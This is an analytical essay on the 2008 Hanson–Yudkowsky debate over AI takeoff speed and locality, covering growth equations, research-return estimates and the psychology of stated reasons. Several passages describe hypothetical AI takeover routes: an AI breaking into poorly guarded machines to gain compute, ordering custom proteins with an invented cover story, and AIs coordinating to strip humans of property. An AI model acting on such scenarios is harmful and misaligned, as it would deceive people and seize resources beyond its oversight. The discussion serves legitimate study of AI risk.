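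This is a large acceleration from workers no smarter than we are. It is still much slower than the doubling every week to every month that Hanson forecast in 2008, based on his series of historical growth jumps.

In one variation of the model, technology improves with experience, which economists call *learning by doing*. Hanson chose values that again gave a doubling time of 16 years. He then let machines take over a little human work by lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and the doubling time dropped to 13 months. At 0.24, the equations no longer had a steady solution, and growth accelerated without end. Hanson went back to fixed rates of progress for the rest of the paper because he wanted conservative estimates.

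This variation explains why Yudkowsky and Hanson described the paper differently. Yudkowsky complained that it treated Moore's Law as something that happens by itself, and Hanson answered that he had used learning by doing. Each was right about a different part of the paper. The variation also shows that Hanson had written equations that could produce runaway growth ten years before he argued against Yudkowsky's version of it.

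More important for the debate, Hanson's model implicitly assumes that every firm has access to the same technology and the same computer prices, so no project can get ahead of the others. Because this assumption makes any takeoff in the model global, the equations can show how fast a shared takeoff might be, but they are not evidence that a takeoff would be shared.

### Yudkowsky's mind that rewrites itself

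Yudkowsky's model starts with a single mind. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", he divided problem-solving into levels. Natural selection designed the human brain, the brain's circuits do the thinking, and people use that thinking to discover methods such as science. They use those methods to gain knowledge, which they apply to particular problems, such as building a bridge. Until now, solving such problems has hardly changed the brain itself.

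Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI can treat this like any other programming task, but if it uses such an algorithm itself, it can install the improved version and start the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky reserved the word *recursion* for this kind of loop, in which the final product of a chain of work changes the mind that started the chain.

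Yudkowsky did not think every such loop takes off. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can speed itself up by compiling itself, but only once. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise some of its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky compared such loops to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average but grows without limit at 1.0006.

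He also insisted that different ways of adding brainpower have different effects. Four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, because each generation of ideas builds on the one before. Hanson combined all these kinds of brainpower into a single labour term. He defended this as the usual starting point, since modelling only the speed of thought means assuming that the number of workers and their training stay constant. He allowed that research might need its own formula.

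Yudkowsky replied that if chips become a hundred times faster, a laboratory whose researchers run as software can run the same staff a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many researchers, or choose any mixture of the two. The laboratory will choose whatever works best, so it must gain at least as much as it would from speed alone. This reasoning holds for thinking, but research also needs experiments and factories, which do not speed up just because the researchers do.

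### The upload equation

Yudkowsky worked out one simple case in full, in which the people who design computer chips are emulations running on those chips. He called the case unrealistic and said it avoided the interesting part of the problem, because the emulations get faster but not smarter.

Suppose chip speed s has grown exponentially with time, so that s = e^t in suitable units. If this progress really depends on thought and not on the calendar, speed grows exponentially with the amount of research time, y, so that s = e^y. Emulated researchers live through subjective time at the speed of their chips, so y increases at the rate s:

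dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, divide both sides by e^y and integrate. The result is e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and so

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. If y starts at zero, C is 1. One unit of time is how long chips originally took to become e times faster, which is about 26 months if speed doubles every 18 months. So y reaches infinity after about 26 months. Adding up separate doublings gives 36 months. The equation gives a shorter time because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for the next full doubling.

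Takeoff could be fast even with bottlenecks. Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stalling for ten years of research. Researchers already running 64 times faster than people would get through those ten years in about eight weeks.

Yudkowsky also used the example to define a strong loop. If today's chip designers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't study them, he guessed that chips would double every seventeen months instead of eighteen. But if the emulated designers received chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would be 64 times as fast. Hanson objected that the test doesn't show where a weak loop ends and a strong one begins, and he couldn't see how to apply it to more realistic models. His objection is fair for cases in the middle, which are probably the ones that matter.

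### One exponent behind the argument about speed

A slightly more general equation covers most of the cases the two men discussed. Let S be a system's ability to improve itself, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^p

where S starts at 1. The exponent p measures how much each gain in ability speeds up the next. When p is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, which is ordinary exponential growth. The emulated chip designers have p = 2. Their speed is s = e^y, so it rises at the rate e^y × dy/dt, which is s².

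Integrating gives the time needed to reach any level S:

t = (S^(1−p) − 1) / (1 − p), or t = ln S when p = 1

The table shows how long a thousandfold gain takes. The last column describes a rival that starts 10% behind, grows according to the same equation and learns nothing from the leader.

| p | Time for a thousandfold gain | Rival's ability when the leader reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 9 |
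| 1.1 | 5.0 | 811 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 949 |
| 1/2 | 61 | 997 |

Much of the argument about speed was about the value of p. Hanson wrote that in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate, which amounts to saying that p stays near 1. He thought Yudkowsky got an explosion by choosing two factors that help each other and leaving out everything that holds them back. Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would either stall or race ahead, which corresponds to a p well below or well above 1.

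The space in between looks wider in the table than he implied. Growth stays exponential forever only if p is exactly 1. But a thousandfold gain takes between five and ten units of time for any p from 0.9 to 1.1, so a process near the threshold could look quite smooth over the period that matters. Yudkowsky would need a reason to think p is far from 1, as it is for the emulated designers.

The equation also leaves the unit of time open. At p = 2 a thousandfold gain takes about one unit, which could be a day or a century. Yudkowsky argued for a short time by counting computer operations. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered the range between them narrow on a scale running from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so a takeoff should last either less than a week or more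 than a century. Taken literally, this would give anything, including building a bridge, about an 80% chance of taking less than a week. Yudkowsky called it a "pretty naive" version of the argument. Human timescales have no special place on the scale of possible times, but AI projects depend on programmers, power stations and chip factories, which have their own timescales.

The curve for a given p is also the same whether S measures the ability of one program in a basement or of the whole world economy. In Hanson's learning-by-doing variation, growth accelerates for everyone at once. The exponent affects who wins only if projects are isolated, as the last column of the table assumes. In that case, a 10% lead becomes more than a hundredfold at p = 2, stays the same at p = 1, and nearly disappears at p = 1/2. If the rival can copy most of what the leader discovers, the column doesn't apply,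 whatever p is.

### Diminishing returns and the chimpanzee comparison

Hanson doubted a high p mainly because people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Yudkowsky cited human evolution in response.

Yudkowsky's argument treats natural selection as a designer of roughly constant skill, with no insight and no ability to improve itself. If better brains became much harder to find as brains improved, its progress should have slowed dramatically. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Brains did not grow enormously either. A human brain is about three times the size expected in a primate of our build, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He concluded that returns had not fallen on the way to human intelligence and may even have risen.

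Yudkowsky admitted that blind search could have steady returns where an intelligent designer would have diminishing ones, because evolution tries small changes at random while an engineer looks for the big improvements and makes them early. He considered this a small loophole, but it is the situation in which Hanson's point about easy improvements applies. The comparison with evolution also stops at the human level, and the fast part of the takeoff Yudkowsky predicts happens mostly above that level.

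For that part, Yudkowsky relied on the brain's visible flaws. Scientists spend only a little of their mental effort on the insights that matter, and he estimated that removing the waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car. The flaws show that better minds are possible, but p depends on how hard those minds are to find.

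Yudkowsky described another route to a sudden jump, which depends less on how hard it is to find better designs. An AI running on a thousand processors might have fifty years' worth of planned improvements to itself. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power, by breaking into badly defended machines or by renting them. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. The unstated premise is that a lot of idle or poorly guarded computing power is available when the AI wants it, and that nobody else has already put it to the same use.

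### What recent estimates of research returns assume

Researchers have since tried to measure something close to p from the history of AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the terms "foom" and "fizzle" from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose AI systems do their own research and improve their software by some percentage. Progress then accelerates (foom) if the better software raises research output by a larger percentage, and slows down (fizzle) if the percentage is smaller.

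The usual measure is r, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Its link to p is simple if AI does all the research. Let R be the total effort so far, so that S = R^r, and let new effort arrive at the rate S. Then

dS/dt = r × S^(2 − 1/r)

so p = 2 − 1/r. Both measures have their threshold at 1. As r grows without limit, p approaches 2, the value for Yudkowsky's emulated chip designers. His example is therefore the extreme case, in which ideas never become harder to find.

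*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. A thousandfold gain would take about 61 units of time if r is 0.7, but about 1.8 if r is 1.5. The post calls for experiments because the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

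These calculations treat research as depending on effort alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds computing power as a separate input, since researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires that AI improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, and that research labour can replace computing power fairly easily. Economists call the measure of this ease the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for scarce computing power with more research labour, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits research output however much labour is added.

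Fixed computing power can put a low ceiling on research output. In a standard formula that weights labour and computing power equally, if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed, output grows about 266-fold when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, output does not quite double, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it. Yudkowsky's chip designers avoided this limit because he gave them robots and sensors that sped up along with their minds.

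All of the estimates of r assume that what held for human researchers will hold for AI researchers, so the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about Moore's Law applies to them too. A value well above 1 would be good evidence for a fast takeoff, but because the estimates describe progress across whole areas of AI, it would not show whether the takeoff would happen in one laboratory or across the entire field.

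### Architecture and content

Hanson came to think that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of a mind's power comes from its overall design. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he called a system's small, separable features its *content* and its most important and least separable features its *architecture*. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share common standards, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead of the others. If most of the improvement comes from a few deep insights into architecture, a small team could find them and keep them to itself.

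Hanson had compared minds to economies and cells, and in 2010 he added a comparison to cities. Land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, almost entirely because of how people had organized what was on it, and no one really understands why that organization works so well. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have gotten many details right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody would know enough to redesign one from scratch.

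The comparison partly assumes its conclusion, because a city is harder to experiment on than a program. A programmer can copy a program, change one part, run the copy overnight and then delete it. That would make architectural improvements easier to find in software than in New York, even if minds are just as complicated as cities.

The difference between them showed in their views of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's later project, in which staff spent years entering facts and common-sense rules by hand. Hanson admired it. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge, and proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random string to see what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well after such a change, but he expected most of Cyc's apparent understanding to vanish. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard were replaced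 with a random one.

They came closer to agreeing when Yudkowsky asked whether a baby is an example of raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson said that genes also tell a baby which patterns to look for, and that parents direct its attention to useful ones. Yudkowsky replied that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that he expected to build in less at the start. Hanson still thought an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

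Part of this dispute is about words. Yudkowsky counted knowing how to look for causes as architecture, and his model of a deep insight was *Bayes nets*, diagrams that represent which things influence which. Hanson counted anything that helps a mind direct its attention as content. They could have agreed on every part of a working AI and still disagreed about whether to call its most valuable parts architecture or content. A takeoff depends on whether other projects can copy those parts, which can't be determined from the label. Rivals might be able to copy even a brilliant architectural idea from a one-page description, but be unable to use a huge store of content outside the system that learned it.

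### Twenty insights and twenty orders of magnitude

Hanson also asked how many insights a takeover would need. Suppose a project finds twenty, each of which doubles its AI's effectiveness and so helps it to find the next. Its ability grows by a factor of

2^20 = 1,048,576

or about a million. Hanson wrote that this would be "nowhere near enough". Three days later he put the gain required at more than twenty orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10^20, which he rounded to sixty doublings. It is closer to 66. Sixty doublings in a week would mean one every 2.8 hours.

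Ten of the twenty orders of magnitude in Hanson's figure came from the world's population. He measured ability by something like economic output and rounded the number of people up to ten billion, so an AI that could overpower them all would need about 10^10 times the capacity of one person. The other ten cover the AI's growth from its starting point to the level of one human. He did not calculate this part, saying only that the AI would presumably start out far less capable than a person.

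Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end. He expected programmers to spend some years getting the AI to the point where it could improve itself. From there, it would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and further gains would follow.

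Hanson's twenty insights, which he offered as obviously too few, would take an AI to the top of Yudkowsky's range, six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million. The two were much closer than their tone suggests on how much design insights would have to improve the AI. They disagreed about how much power a takeover requires. Hanson assumed that whoever takes over the world must have about as much capacity as the rest of it combined, while Yudkowsky assumed that one decisive technology would let a much smaller system win.

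They had touched on this premise on 2 December while discussing manufacturing. Hanson pointed out that production often favours large plants, because a vessel's cost rises with its surface area, which grows more slowly than its volume. The less local manufacturing is, the harder it is for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky thought the AI could order custom proteins from ordinary laboratories and invent a cover story. Hanson answered that a week-old program would then have to know enough to turn a few parcels of protein into an industry stronger than everyone else's. Neither offered evidence about how hard that step would be, although Yudkowsky's lower figure depends on it.

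### Whether AIs can share what they learn

A takeoff can be as fast as Yudkowsky expected and still be global, provided improvements spread. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he argued that they would not. A programmer starting a new AI project in 2008 could sometimes get a database of examples, but could not buy what another AI had learned and plug it in. Even two copies of the same program that learned about apples separately would store the idea in different forms and need a common language to exchange it. Exchange is harder between programs with different designs, and an improvement to one program's code may not apply to another's.

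Yudkowsky conceded that sufficiently advanced AIs could trade insights. But he thought an AI that understood another's algorithms well enough to adapt them would already understand the theory of AI, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then.

Yudkowsky also doubted Hanson's picture of many specialized AIs that match human ability only in combination. He thought that an ability such as biological research draws on most of the mind, so a machine that could do it as people do could also learn many other jobs. He compared a machine that could do such research but not learn other jobs to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

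Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of forms. Inventors tried steam-powered cars, and cities sent post through pneumatic tubes. People then learn what works and settle on common standards, and those who keep odd designs fall behind. Academics in AI had little reason to make their systems compatible, because they gained more from publishing papers. Companies with customers would try much harder. He thought a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat an established group whose members could build on one another's work.

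Yudkowsky and Hanson had swapped methods. Yudkowsky, who usually warned against projecting the present forward, based his case on how AI research looked in 2008 and said that anyone who expected a change had to argue for it. Hanson expected the present pattern to break, and the history of other technologies supported him. His examples make some convergence on standards likely, but they don't establish when it would happen, and standards that arrive after one project has taken off would come too late.

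A slower takeoff weakens the case for a local takeoff, even if designs remain incompatible, because rivals and governments have longer to notice, copy or interfere. When Yudkowsky said that a takeoff might last two years, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is hard but not unheard of.

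Projects could also limit the damage on purpose. Hanson's example was the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who can respond to a threatening country by buying control of it. AI developers could likewise buy shares in one another, so the losers of the race would own part of the winner. That would spread the profits of a local takeoff among investors, but only if the AI kept respecting their shares.

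### Whether the law would protect people

Yudkowsky thought humanity would be in danger even if AIs shared all their improvements with each other, because those improvements would reach emulated humans only with great difficulty and biological humans not at all. People would be like a country that cannot adopt new technology, and the AIs would have little reason to trade with them.

Hanson had found something similar in his growth model, where wages can fall below what a person needs to live on. He noted that people might still grow rich if they kept a constant share of the world's capital. Even a small share would be enough, because an economy that doubles every month grows more than a thousandfold in ten months. People who owned 0.1% of it would by then receive about as much as the whole economy had produced at the start. But this result depends on the model's assumption that others would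 continue to honour their ownership.

Hanson argued in the debate that AIs would have a reason not to rob or kill humans. They would need property rights and courts to settle conflicts among themselves, and robbing or killing humans would weaken the rules that protected each AI from the others. He would also require developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs caused, as he would require of people who breed pit bulls. Insurers worried about a large claim would then insist on tests, which would slow development.

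Yudkowsky answered that removing the humans would be "a trivial coordination problem" for minds that can read one another's source code. He said these minds could agree to take everything from one clearly defined group and keep the rest of the law. He thought people respect property partly because of evolved feelings of honour, which an AI might lack. In his view, a society of truly selfish humans would fall apart or spend vastly more on policing. Hanson said most economists would disagree, since they think they understand how selfish agents cooperate and would expect such a society to spend only somewhat more on policing.

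Yudkowsky's reply has more historical support than Hanson allowed. Governments have often taken one minority's property while continuing to enforce contracts among everybody else. Hanson himself predicted that future creatures would not enforce a system that gave most of the world's income to a few "ancients", such as people from our time who are still alive, but would probably still enforce limited rights to things like land and sunlight. This assumes that they can cancel some old claims without endangering their own, which also supports Yudkowsky's reply. Yudkowsky asked him to describe how the AIs would reject the larger claims, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

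The argument about law bears on how dangerous a global takeoff would be. It offers much less reassurance about a local one, because a single AI stronger than everyone else combined would have no equals and so wouldn't need courts to protect it from them. Hanson could feel fairly safe only if he was right about both locality and the law, since a mistake about either would give reason for Yudkowsky's worry.

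## Stated reasons and the actual causes of belief

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave each other dozens of reasons for their forecasts. But people often give reasons that had little to do with how they reached their view, so an opponent can refute those reasons without changing anyone's mind. Yudkowsky raised this problem near the end of the debate, in his 6 December 2008 post "Is That Your True Rejection?"

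### What a true rejection is

Strangers who heard Yudkowsky's views on superintelligence often objected that he had no PhD, and some advised him to get one. He thought this was bad advice. Nobody raised the objection when he wrote about human reasoning, although he had no PhD in that either. He expected that if he earned the degree, the same people would say that lots of people have PhDs and that he should come back when he had tenure at a major university. He suspected that they had first dismissed the idea because it resembled science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had then looked for a reason only when asked.

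Yudkowsky defined a person's *true rejection* of a claim as whatever was decisive "as a matter of historical fact" when they first rejected it. This may be quite different from the best reason for rejecting the claim, which the person may never have heard. It may also differ from a *crux*, a belief that, if they changed it, would change their mind about the main question.

Suppose a student dismisses foom because it reminds her of a film. Ten years later she works for a chip maker and doubts foom because new chip factories take years to build. Her true rejection is still the film. Her crux is probably the factories, since she would take foom seriously if she learned that an AI could manage without them. Yudkowsky tested the PhD objection by asking whether a PhD would change anyone's mind, which is a test for a crux rather than a true rejection. A crux is usually more useful to look for, because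 people can outgrow whatever caused their first reaction.

Yudkowsky had some evidence that meeting a stated objection often fails to persuade people. Critics of Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology, had told him to supply technical details or come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and earned a doctorate under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but Yudkowsky had not heard of any critic who changed their mind as a result. Yudkowsky's institute had responded to similar complaints by starting a software project and appointing a professor as director of research. Neither step seemed to make the institute more credible, but support from famous people such as the investor Peter Thiel did.

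Hanson replied that there need not be a single true objection, because many factors can combine to produce an estimate. These could include whether Yudkowsky had a PhD, whether people with PhDs had reviewed his claims, and what those reviewers thought.

His reply weakens Yudkowsky's evidence considerably. A listener might start at even odds on a claim, then count five separate things against it, each by a factor of three, including the speaker's lack of a PhD. Her odds are then 1 to 3⁵, or 1 to 243, which is a probability of about 0.4%. If the speaker earns a PhD, her odds rise to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. She still rejects the claim, and the speaker concludes that the missing PhD was never her real objection, although it counted as much as each of the others. Yudkowsky's practical advice is still sound, because it is worth finding out how much answering an objection would change the listener's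 mind before spending six years on it.

### Nine places to look

If two reasonable people could easily lay their true rejections on the table, Yudkowsky argued, they would settle their disagreement at the first meeting. A disagreement that lasts should therefore have sources that are hard to communicate or hard to expose. He listed nine kinds, of which five are mainly hard to communicate:

- Uncommon but well-supported scientific knowledge or mathematics, such as Hanson's knowledge of growth theory.
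- Long inferential distances, meaning that the listener would have to accept many unfamiliar steps before the conclusion made sense. Yudkowsky had spread his account of Friendly AI over many earlier posts.
- Intuitions that are hard to put into words, perhaps because they come from a specific mental picture. Hanson pictured a mind as something like a city, while Yudkowsky pictured a single machine, more like a car.
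- The outlook of a profession, which may have good reasons behind it.
- Patterns that a person has learned to recognize from experience. When Hanson looked at AI research, he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

The other four are mainly hard to expose, because the person may not be aware of them or may not want to admit them:

- Sheer habits of thought. Yudkowsky said he did not spend much time thinking about more than one mind at once, which economists do routinely.
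- An emotional commitment to a particular outcome.
- Fear that someone will expose a past mistake.
- Deep self-deception for the sake of pride or some other personal benefit.

Both debaters had a stake in their views. Hanson had written a paper on the economics of machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky had built his career around the dangers of AI. But having a stake in a belief is not evidence that the stake caused it. A belief that comes from a source on this list can also be right, since experience and professional training are often good guides.

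### Rival diagnoses

Over the next three days, both men tried to identify the source of their disagreement. Hanson went first. In "Wrapping Up", he traced it to locality and, behind that, to the power of architecture. Yudkowsky's confidence and passion also puzzled him. If Yudkowsky had revolutionary clues that explained them, Hanson asked, "why can't he tell us?" Yudkowsky's list suggests that a person can have good evidence that he cannot pass on in a few weeks of posts.

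In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that he exhausted himself on his daily walk asking why he believed what he did about how much of AI depends on large insights. He was trying to find the reason, or else to doubt the belief enough to reconsider it. He did not see how Hanson could have done any of this for him, and presumed that he had no better access to Hanson's reasons than Hanson had to his.

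Yudkowsky guessed that the human-like black boxes in Hanson's forecasts came from an economist's outlook, and he also suspected an emotional source. Hanson had described the attempt to build a Friendly AI as "total war" and the result as "a God to rule us all", so he was presumably picturing something very different from what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people could suspect him of the same fault, because he was unwilling to accept a future in which AIs with arbitrary motives did most of the work in the solar system.

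In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson took up the suggestion to look deeper by contrasting two stories about history. In his own story, cells, minds and economies slowly accumulate useful innovations through competition, and no individual matters much. In the story he attributed to Yudkowsky, a small team of geniuses builds a god that remakes the universe according to whatever they taught it to love. Yudkowsky did not recognize himself in this. He wrote on 15 December that in the story he told himself, the enemy was his own tendency to get everything wrong when dealing with such extreme forces. He could have been mistaken about which story moved him, but Hanson gave no independent evidence that he was.

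The exchange revealed a difference in values. When Yudkowsky asked how values might change in Hanson's future, Hanson suggested that emulations might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive, which did not seem terrible to him. This difference cannot change how likely a local takeoff is, but it might have affected how much evidence each man wanted before accepting a future he disliked.

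Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate in January 2013, concentrated on the arguments and gave little space to emotions. He asked whether growth economics or Yudkowsky's concept of optimization was the better tool, how much an AI would depend on outside resources, and how easily AIs could share knowledge. He reported each man's view of the main disagreement without choosing between the two.

The best support for Hanson's first diagnosis came from the Jane Street debate in 2011. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky said that the whole question depended strongly on whether the causes of intelligence come in many little pieces that people develop in many different places. A few days later, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. He added that if there were many such insights, a team that found one at the right moment might build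 an AI that knew more than the rest of the world within weeks. They gave nearly the same account of their disagreement, and Hanson had spelled out what could follow if he was wrong. This still does not explain why one expected large pieces and the other small ones, though their different experience of AI research is probably part of the reason.

### Was "unvetted" Hanson's real objection?

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted, and Yudkowsky's most specific question about Hanson's reasons concerned this complaint. Each man had a model of an economy in which machines do the work of researchers or other workers. Yudkowsky's was the equation for chip designers who run on their own chips, and Hanson's was in his 1998 growth paper. Both models were new and described a world nobody had observed, and most economists would probably have dismissed their results.

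Yudkowsky asked readers to compare how well past experience supported each model, ignoring the models' conclusions and the fact that one looked more like an economics paper. He thought Hanson's model was at best even with his own, and that his own might be ahead because it introduced fewer new quantities and laws. He then asked whether Hanson was applying his rule against unvetted abstractions even-handedly, or whether he had other objections to Yudkowsky's premises and conclusions, which might well be good ones. Four days earlier, he had asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it counted as unvetted, and whether Hanson could state his criterion.

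Hanson did not state one. He answered that specialists in economic growth could judge which model was better vetted, though most readers could not. He also said he had given more detailed objections. One was that a model in which only researchers' speed matters leaves out a great deal, since a company such as Intel balances that speed against salaries and experience.

Yudkowsky had no problem with the detailed objections. But the specialists had studied only human economies, and he wanted them to say which parts of each model they considered vetted, and on what evidence. Hanson suggested asking his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialized in intelligence and growth. Jones had read and liked Hanson's paper, but he and Hanson had not discussed Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky seemed content with this, but when he and Hanson posted summaries of their positions a few days later, neither cited a verdict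 from Jones.

Hanson had a fair point about the parts of his model, since economists had used its production function and its treatment of labour for decades. But nobody had tested the most important step, letting machines replace people throughout the economy, and tested parts can fail when combined in a new way. So Yudkowsky was right that the word "unvetted" did not clearly separate the two models.

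Hanson's stated objection was probably not a pretext. He accepted a startling result from his own model, an economy whose doubling time is measured in months, so a strange conclusion was not enough to make him reject it. He had also set aside the runaway version of that model, so he treated his own runaway equations about as harshly as Yudkowsky's.

This suggests that Hanson's fuller objection was a distrust of runaway growth in any model, because such models are easy to write and real cases are rare. He had written on 4 December that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens says little" about whether one will happen. That is a reasonable ground for demanding more of Yudkowsky's model than of one that predicts steady growth. But it is partly a judgement about the conclusion, and Hanson obscured this by complaining that the method was unvetted.

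### How well people know their own reasons

Yudkowsky's approach relies on people being able to find the sources of their own beliefs. On 9 December he described three tests he applied to his predictions. He asked himself what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it, how worried he was about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed, and how indignant he would feel if nature ignored his analysis. The last two tests can show how strongly he held a belief but not what caused it, so for the cause he had only his own answer to the first.

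Psychologists have long doubted the reasons people give for their beliefs and choices. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* cites a well-known 1977 article on the question by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, "Telling more than we can know". In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. They had little chance of noticing its effect by introspection, because each shopper saw only one arrangement and the effect appears only when someone compares many shoppers.

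Later experiments tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they did not make. In the first study of *choice blindness*, Johansson and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of female faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had.

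Their explanations also sounded normal. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that other researchers have found the effect in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

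In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the usual interpretation. They point out that researchers treat a swap as unnoticed if participants do not mention it, although participants are not asked to. In their first experiment, 41 people chose one colour photograph from each of 30 pairs on a computer, which swapped eight of the choices. Participants looked at each supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

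Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 84%. Ten of the 41 participants had mentioned no swaps during the experiment, but they later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of these ten explained that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more at swaps they did not report than at their genuine choices.

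The 84% may overstate what people noticed at the time, because by then they knew what to look for and could have worked out some swaps from memory. But about nine in ten of the pairs they picked out were right, and the pupil measurements also suggest that they noticed swaps at the time. The study is good evidence that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. Some people may still have been fooled in the original experiment, where a photograph they had just been handed may have been more convincing than a picture on a screen.

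Of the ten people who kept quiet about the swap, eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing a picture they had not chosen. Whether people fail to notice a swap or just go along with it, they can fluently give reasons that have nothing to do with how they chose, which is a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons.

Quick choices between pictures are very different from opinions people have held and defended for years, so these experiments cannot show that Hanson or Yudkowsky misunderstood himself. The debaters also had written records to check their memories against. Hanson had written his growth paper ten years earlier, so he did not invent its reasoning to answer Yudkowsky.

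Dates can also rule out a possible cause of a belief. *Analyzing disagreements*, a page on a personal wiki, describes how Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew opposite conclusions from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky saw a single project with a simple algorithm suddenly surpass human players. Christiano thought that people hadn't tried very hard at Go before because it had too little economic value, and that the program succeeded more because of good implementation than basic insights. AlphaGo Zero may be good evidence for one of their views, but it appeared nine years after the debate, so it cannot be why Yudkowsky first expected a local takeoff.

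### Explaining the other side's belief

The causes of someone else's belief are even harder to find, yet people readily name them. Hanson tried to explain this readiness in a January 2009 post, written a month after the debate and reprinted in *Our Thinking*. He argued that people explain their own conclusions by details such as arguments and evidence, but other people's by broad traits such as background, interests and biases. In his example, an educated person who argues for the value of education assumes that an uneducated critic is belittling something the critic lacks. He finds it much less plausible that he himself is celebrating something he has. He knows that his interests might bias him, so he assumes he has already corrected for them.

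Hanson called this his best account of disagreement, and it fits the debate he had just had. He had based his own forecast on growth research while saying that Yudkowsky's scenario flattered "Einstein wannabes". Yudkowsky had credited his own view to years of looking inside the black box, and Hanson's to the outlook of an economist. In 2010 Hanson tentatively read some new experiments as supporting a different account, in which people treat strangers' opinions as incidental details that influence them on small questions but not on large ones.

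Psychological explanations of an opponent's beliefs tend to end a discussion because the opponent can do little to rebut them. If Yudkowsky denied being attracted to stories about heroic geniuses, Hanson could answer that someone with an unconscious attraction would deny it too. The opponent can also usually make a similar charge in return. If Hanson suggested that a future shaped by genius might appeal to a designer of minds, Yudkowsky could reply that one shaped by impersonal competition might appeal to an economist. Neither charge helps to estimate how many deep insights remain to be found.

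Hanson published his post about gods on 9 December, in the last week of the debate. Two days later, he and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether considering everyone's wishes fairly is just another way of imposing your own. Yudkowsky objected that this logic would make George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. By 15 December, he was asking Hanson to reveal his character by saying what he would do with unlimited power.

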